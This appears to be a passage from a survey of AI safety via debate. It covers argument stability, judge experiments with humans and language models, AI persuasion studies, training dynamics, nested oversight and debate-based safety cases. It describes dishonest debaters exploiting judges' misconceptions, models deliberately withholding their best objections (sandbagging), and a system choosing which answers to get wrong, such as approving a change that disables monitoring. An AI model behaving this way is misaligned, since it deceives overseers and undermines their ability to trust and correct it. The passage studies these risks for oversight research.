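The kind of equilibrium also affects training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he stays close to his best response. If Bob has a dominant strategy, he can learn one way of playing that stays good as Alice changes. A single debate may still give him a weak signal, because at ten levels with ρ = 4 he might catch a lying Alice only once in a million debates.

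Both protocols require an honest Alice to know the answers to her subclaims, but Bob needs much less knowledge under the new one. In the PSPACE debates of Irving and colleagues, he had to identify the false half, whereas here he only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the parts. He also has to solve the weighting problem, which can have a condition for each of up to 2<sup>*q*</sup> sets of answers. For a majority vote, he can write down the solution directly.

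### Why no protocol can do better with a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that about ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions to human judgement are unavoidable under certain conditions. They give the checker every advantage they can: an honest Bob, the complete tree of subclaims, and as much conversation with Alice as it wants. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, a checker that is wrong with probability at most δ needs at least

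$$m\ge(1-2\delta)\,\rho^{d}$$

questions. For ρ = 4, ten levels and an error rate of 5%, that is about 944,000.

The proof extends the case of the two lawyers who disagree about a single clause. Because Alice's argument is sensitive at every level, there is a set of statements that can reverse the conclusion, and the probability that the checker asks about any of them is at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. If a judge disagreed about exactly those statements, the right answer would change, but the checker would usually see no difference. With 1,000 questions, the probability that it detects the difference is below 0.1%.

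The proof assumes that the final statements all involve different questions. If a thousand of them involved the same question, one answer would settle them all. The proof also treats human judgement as a black box, so the checker can't predict one verdict from others. With a lawyer, the checker might be able to predict the verdict on one clause from verdicts on similar clauses.

Li and colleagues think the black-box assumption is the one future protocols would have to relax, though they think it implausible that methods like sum-check will carry over to human judgement. They also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes hopes for something similar. In the debate about RSA-2048, both debaters understand enough mathematics to see quickly whether a lemma about the primality test is right, although neither can find the factors. A protocol that could detect this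 difference might accept some honest arguments that are long and unstable.

### Which real arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science and some legal arguments. Mathematical proofs are at the other extreme, because one false line can ruin a proof of any length. The researchers suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. Joining a few parts with "and" keeps ρ small, since two parts that must both hold have a ρ of only 2.

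The NP and coNP claims from written proofs also differ in stability. To show that a contract has a bad clause, Alice can point to one, and the conclusion depends on that clause alone, so ρ is 1. To show that none of 10,000 clauses is bad, she needs all 10,000 statements to be true, so ρ is 10,000. Stability matters when Bob can't recognise a bad clause by reading it. If he can, he can still check the second claim by going through a full transcript and naming any bad clause he finds.

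Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate in which Alice supplies tests for a large code change. Bob may doubt any one test, though many together can make it likely that the code usually behaves as intended. But the claim that the code has no security hole depends on every line, however many tests the code passes.

Stability protects the judge against false statements about the papers, but the rule for drawing conclusions from them also has to be right. A majority of published papers may have a comfortable ρ of 4, but the papers can still be misleading as a group if journals mostly publish positive results.

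For delicate arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each step and taking a majority vote. They warn that if Alice uses this method, safety depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* describes how pieces that all rely on one mistaken source fail together, while checking them individually reveals nothing unusual.

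The definition of ρ allows for this kind of correlation, so voting alone doesn't reduce ρ. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten steps that must all hold, each supported by 99 pieces of evidence. An adversary can pick one step at random and corrupt 50 of its pieces, which is a majority. Each piece is then wrong with a probability of about 5%, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is about 20, compared with 10 without voting.

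Barnes and Christiano believed in 2020 that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. Nobody has measured how often a stable argument exists for the questions people would want to ask an AI system, or how often the system could find it.

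## People and models in the judge's place

A stable argument still ends in a statement that somebody has to judge, and the theorems about debate assume that this judgement is correct. Since 2022, researchers have tested how often human judges, and language models standing in for them, choose the right answer.

These experiments need debaters who have some advantage over the judge, on questions whose answers the researchers already know. In 2018 few AI systems could reason better than a person about questions worth debating, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters more information than the judge instead. Most of the early experiments do this by letting the debaters read a text that the judge can't see, or can only skim. In others, the judge sees everything and the debaters' only advantage is better reasoning, which is closer to how overseeing a very capable system would work.

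### Debaters who have read the story

The early experiments used questions from QuALITY, a difficult multiple-choice reading test about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations each. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. Those who could only skim the story were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised accuracy to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 67.7% and 71.7%.

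Neither argument addressed the other, so the researchers tried again with rebuttals. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The judges were the 16 best performers of 32 in a pilot, and they had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference small enough to be chance. When the scoring rewarded them for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they gave a wrong answer about 13% of the time with or without the arguments.

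Debate did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The 19 participants, most of them from a university debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge couldn't open the story, but the debaters could reveal short quotations that the software certified as genuine. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and the debates were about two thirds as long as the consultancies.

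Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, more than the one third usually allowed in interactive proofs. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already given, and it was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

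A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each statement (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). This time, debate beat consultancy for both human and language-model judges, who could not see the story.

| Study | Judges | Debaters | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
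| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Near chance (50%) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | Near chance (50%) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about how well current systems would argue, though they are better evidence about the judges.

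The studies also disagree less than their titles suggest. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the debaters' quotations, and found no benefit. The main comparisons in the later studies measure what a whole debate adds, including the quotations. A certified quotation is like a revealed pixel in the digit game, because a debater can choose it but can't forge it. So part of the benefit probably comes from competition bringing out the right evidence, rather than from judges being good at weighing arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage in these reading experiments shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which supports this explanation.

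### Debaters who only reason better

A person overseeing a stronger system may have all the evidence and still not see what follows from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) included tasks of this kind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only on tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On the other tasks, the results of this comparison were mixed.

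Random assignment also makes consultancy look worse than it might be in practice, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it would not have chosen. When Kenton and colleagues let the models choose their side, judges still accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

In a study by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract puzzles with coloured grids, all of which a computer can mark.

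They scored judges by *macro-F1*. For each verdict, "right" or "wrong", an F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct with the share of such cases that the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. It penalises a judge for approving every solution. If 74% of solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of about 42%.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
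|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, and the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the disagreement as if it were testimony, checking the solution much less often once a critic had spoken. The researchers themselves call this a hypothesis, since there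 are only five pairs and ability also differs in other ways.

Removing the rebuttals made no difference, which fits the theory for this kind of problem. The claim that a program is right on every input has the coNP form, and one failing input refutes it, so a single objection is enough if the judge runs the check. The experiment therefore tests only the shortest useful debate, and we learn little from it about arguments that need many rounds or subjects where no failing input exists.

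In a preliminary test, letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference either. Sum-check relies entirely on the verifier's questions to catch a lying prover, but those questions are random, so the prover can't prepare for them. Language models don't seem to ask questions like that unprompted.

### Judges who are wrong together

Even in the best of these results, the judge was wrong in more than one case in ten. A verifier with random errors can fix that by repetition. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

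$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98.$$

By the same calculation, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time if each judge has a 60% chance of holding the same false belief.

Average accuracy is not enough to determine which of these cases applies. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time on three quarters of all questions, and 15% of the time on the remaining quarter, where a common misconception misleads them. Their average is still 60%. But a majority vote of 101 judges will be right on nearly every question in the large group and wrong on nearly every question in the small group. It will therefore be right about 75% of the time, and adding more judges won't help.

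Debate can make this worse, because the debaters have some control over what the judge decides. A liar who knows about the misconception will steer the argument towards it.

Irving and colleagues worried about this in 2018. They called it *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They argued that above some threshold of judge quality, only the debaters' ability limits debate, and that nobody knew whether people are above that threshold. The example of the two groups suggests that the threshold applies to the judge's accuracy on the worst kind of statement a liar can reach, not to the judge's average accuracy.

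The reading experiments hardly test belief bias. The stories are fiction, and in 91% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Judges would start with much stronger opinions in a debate about immigration or the safety of a drug. Even in these debates about fiction, Michael and colleagues found that the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition in 29% of the human debates the judge got wrong, and that the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38%. These percentages come from only about two dozen mistakes, and a mistake could have several causes.

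In defense of debate, Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, giving better ones more weight, and instructing them to report what is known rather than what they believe. They cite research in which measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who was prone to belief bias. In the experiment of Michael and colleagues, each judge in the better half was right in at least 90% of human debates, although some may only have been lucky. A quarter of the debates that judges got wrong ended after a single round, before anyone could answer a lie in the opening statements, so the researchers suggest requiring a second round.

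If researchers know about a shared bias, they can sometimes design around it. Language models tend to favour a debater because of where its statements appear, so Khan and colleagues ran every judgement twice, with the order swapped. This works because the bias has a known direction. Researchers can cancel a misconception in this way only if they already know that it is a misconception.

Another reply is that judges don't have to be right about everything if they know when they can't tell. Khan and colleagues found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate than after a consultancy. But when Michael and colleagues ran debates between humans, judges who said they were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. They were wrong more than twice as often as they thought, and an overseer who felt that sure would stop checking.

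### Persuasion without an opponent

A fallible judge can be persuaded of something false, and AI systems have become very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much further each group of human persuaders moved opinions than a chat about a neutral topic did.

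| Human persuaders | Their effect | The AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

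The experts could win cash prizes, and the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The coaching let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for Claude Opus 4.6.

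Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

How the systems persuaded people should worry anyone who wants people to judge AI arguments. The systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People also almost never sensed when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their impression that the other side had made things up.

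In the terms of the oversight experiments, this work is closer to consultancy than to debate, since each person talked to one persuader and nobody challenged the claims. The positions also had no correct answer, so the researchers could not score people's judgments for accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that making consultants more persuasive made judges less accurate, while making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. This is the best experimental support so far for the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although it comes from questions that certified quotations can often settle.

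When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI system write at human speed and length, it used about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than the coached debaters. Limits on length in a debate may therefore protect judges as well as save their time. Debate experiments usually have such limits already. Khan and colleagues, for instance, limited their debaters to 150 words per statement.

Without such a limit, a dishonest debater could make more claims than the honest one has room to answer. Under the original rules this wouldn't matter, because refuting one claim is enough to win. But Irving and colleagues feared that a judge might still side with a debater whose weaker point had been shown to be misleading, if its other point was emotionally convincing. Leaving many claims unanswered would presumably make this more likely.

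A more basic objection is that training systems to convince people sounds like training them to deceive people. Irving and colleagues agree that it does, but reply that the obvious fixes are worse. For example, rewarding both debaters when both seem honest would encourage them to agree on a consistent lie. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a system to fool whoever gives the rewards, and it has no opponent who is rewarded for exposing the deception.

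### Trained play is not optimal play

That opponent has to play well. The theorems assume that both sides play as well as possible, or nearly so, and training only partly achieves this.

The 84% accuracy could be too low or too high as an estimate of what debate between ideal players would achieve. In 46% of the debates that Michael and colleagues recorded as judged wrongly, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Better debaters should avoid that, so accuracy could rise. But the dishonest debaters may also have missed winning strategies, which are hard to find by reading transcripts.

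For prover-estimator debate, it is possible to work out how close to optimal the players have to be. Suppose that training leaves each of them within α of the best average payoff available, on a scale from −1 to 1. If Alice has a stable argument for the right answer to every question, honesty would earn her at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, so she must be earning at least that minus α. A nearly optimal Bob holds her to the earlier upper bound plus α. Putting the two together gives

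$$\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]\ \ge\ 1-\rho^{\,d+1}(\eta+2\alpha).$$

With ρ = 4 and three levels, ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> is 256. Even if η is zero, α has to be below 0.0001 to guarantee that 95% of answers are right. If α is 0.002, the players would look almost perfect by any ordinary measure and might still be honest, but the theorem would guarantee nothing.

Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Irving and colleagues describe how two debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither tells any, so the first to lie again would win. They suggest training debaters against older versions of themselves, which sometimes prevents this, but note that later versions of the Go program AlphaGo did well without it.

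They also propose letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns. A debater could then trivially discover an intentional lie, but would still have to refute it in front of the judge. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable under their own protocol, where honesty is a dominant strategy.

Some evidence suggests that training helps in practice. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. In one test, models learned to make a single statement, either as debaters or as lone consultants. The judge then read two opposing statements from models of the same kind, with no replies. Judges were more accurate with the models trained for debate, even though the format was identical, so expecting an opponent during training seems to have changed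 what the models wrote. In the same single-statement setting, judges also did better with more skilled consultants, so the harm that Khan and colleagues found from persuasive consultants doesn't always occur.

### Overseeing systems that are further ahead

All of these experiments have a fairly modest gap between judge and debater. Engels and colleagues studied in 2025 how oversight depends on the size of the gap. According to Elasky and colleagues, they used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game about hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. They measured ability by Elo rating, the system that chess players use. If the stronger side is rated *g* points higher, the weaker side wins with probability

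$$\frac{1}{1+10^{\,g/400}},$$

so it wins half the time at a gap of zero and about 9% of the time at a gap of 400.

They were interested in *nested* oversight, a chain in which each system oversees a somewhat stronger one. For the same gap in strength, oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other three games. In all four, it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Longer chains are also more likely to fail. If each link succeeded 90% of the time and failures were independent, all the links in a ten-link chain would succeed only 35% of the time.

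A larger gap isn't always bad for the judge, though. In the table of model pairs, the largest gap was between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and Gemini 3 Flash, at 12.5%, and debate helped there as much as almost anywhere. It didn't help Qwen3-4B, which was much closer to its debaters. A stronger model is harder to oversee, but a copy of it is also a stronger critic, so the two debaters can be equally matched however far ahead of the judge they are. This is the defenders' main reply to the problem of the gap, and it holds only if the judge can check what the critic points to. That is easy for a failing input but may be impossible for a step in an argument about concepts the judge doesn't have.

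### From right answers to a safe system

Even if debate leads judges to the right answer nearly every time, that doesn't amount to an argument for deploying the system that took part. Companies and regulators sometimes ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one based on debate in 2025. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the argument requires debate to supply a reward that people can trust, along with further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

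The experiments with judges address whether the reward can be trusted. A judge who rejects a good answer withholds a reward the model should have received, while one who accepts a bad answer trains the model to use flawed reasoning. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the three pairs where debate helped, it reduced acceptance of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the rejection of right ones.

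Convergence means that training arrives at the kind of play the theorem describes. Exploration is a less familiar worry, which arises because a reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. A debater that never attempts its best objections will never learn to use them. If a capable model avoided them on purpose, its low scores would look like a lack of ability. If the right answer depends on an unstable argument, the honest side cannot win even with perfect training.

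The system has to stay honest in use after training. Under Irving and colleagues' plan, users can take the opening answer without a debate, so no opponent challenges it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of the judge in a consultancy, the format that did worse in most of these experiments. The user has to rely on the training having worked, unless the models keep debating in use, as in doubly efficient debate.

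The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over questions, so it allows a small fraction of dishonest answers. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a system that gives a million answers gets a thousand wrong. This may be acceptable for many uses. For example, a research assistant may still be well worth having if its errors are scattered and colleagues find them when they repeat the work. The same error rate is unacceptable if a single wrong answer can cause serious harm, for instance by approving a change that switches off the monitoring, or if the system can choose which answers to get wrong.
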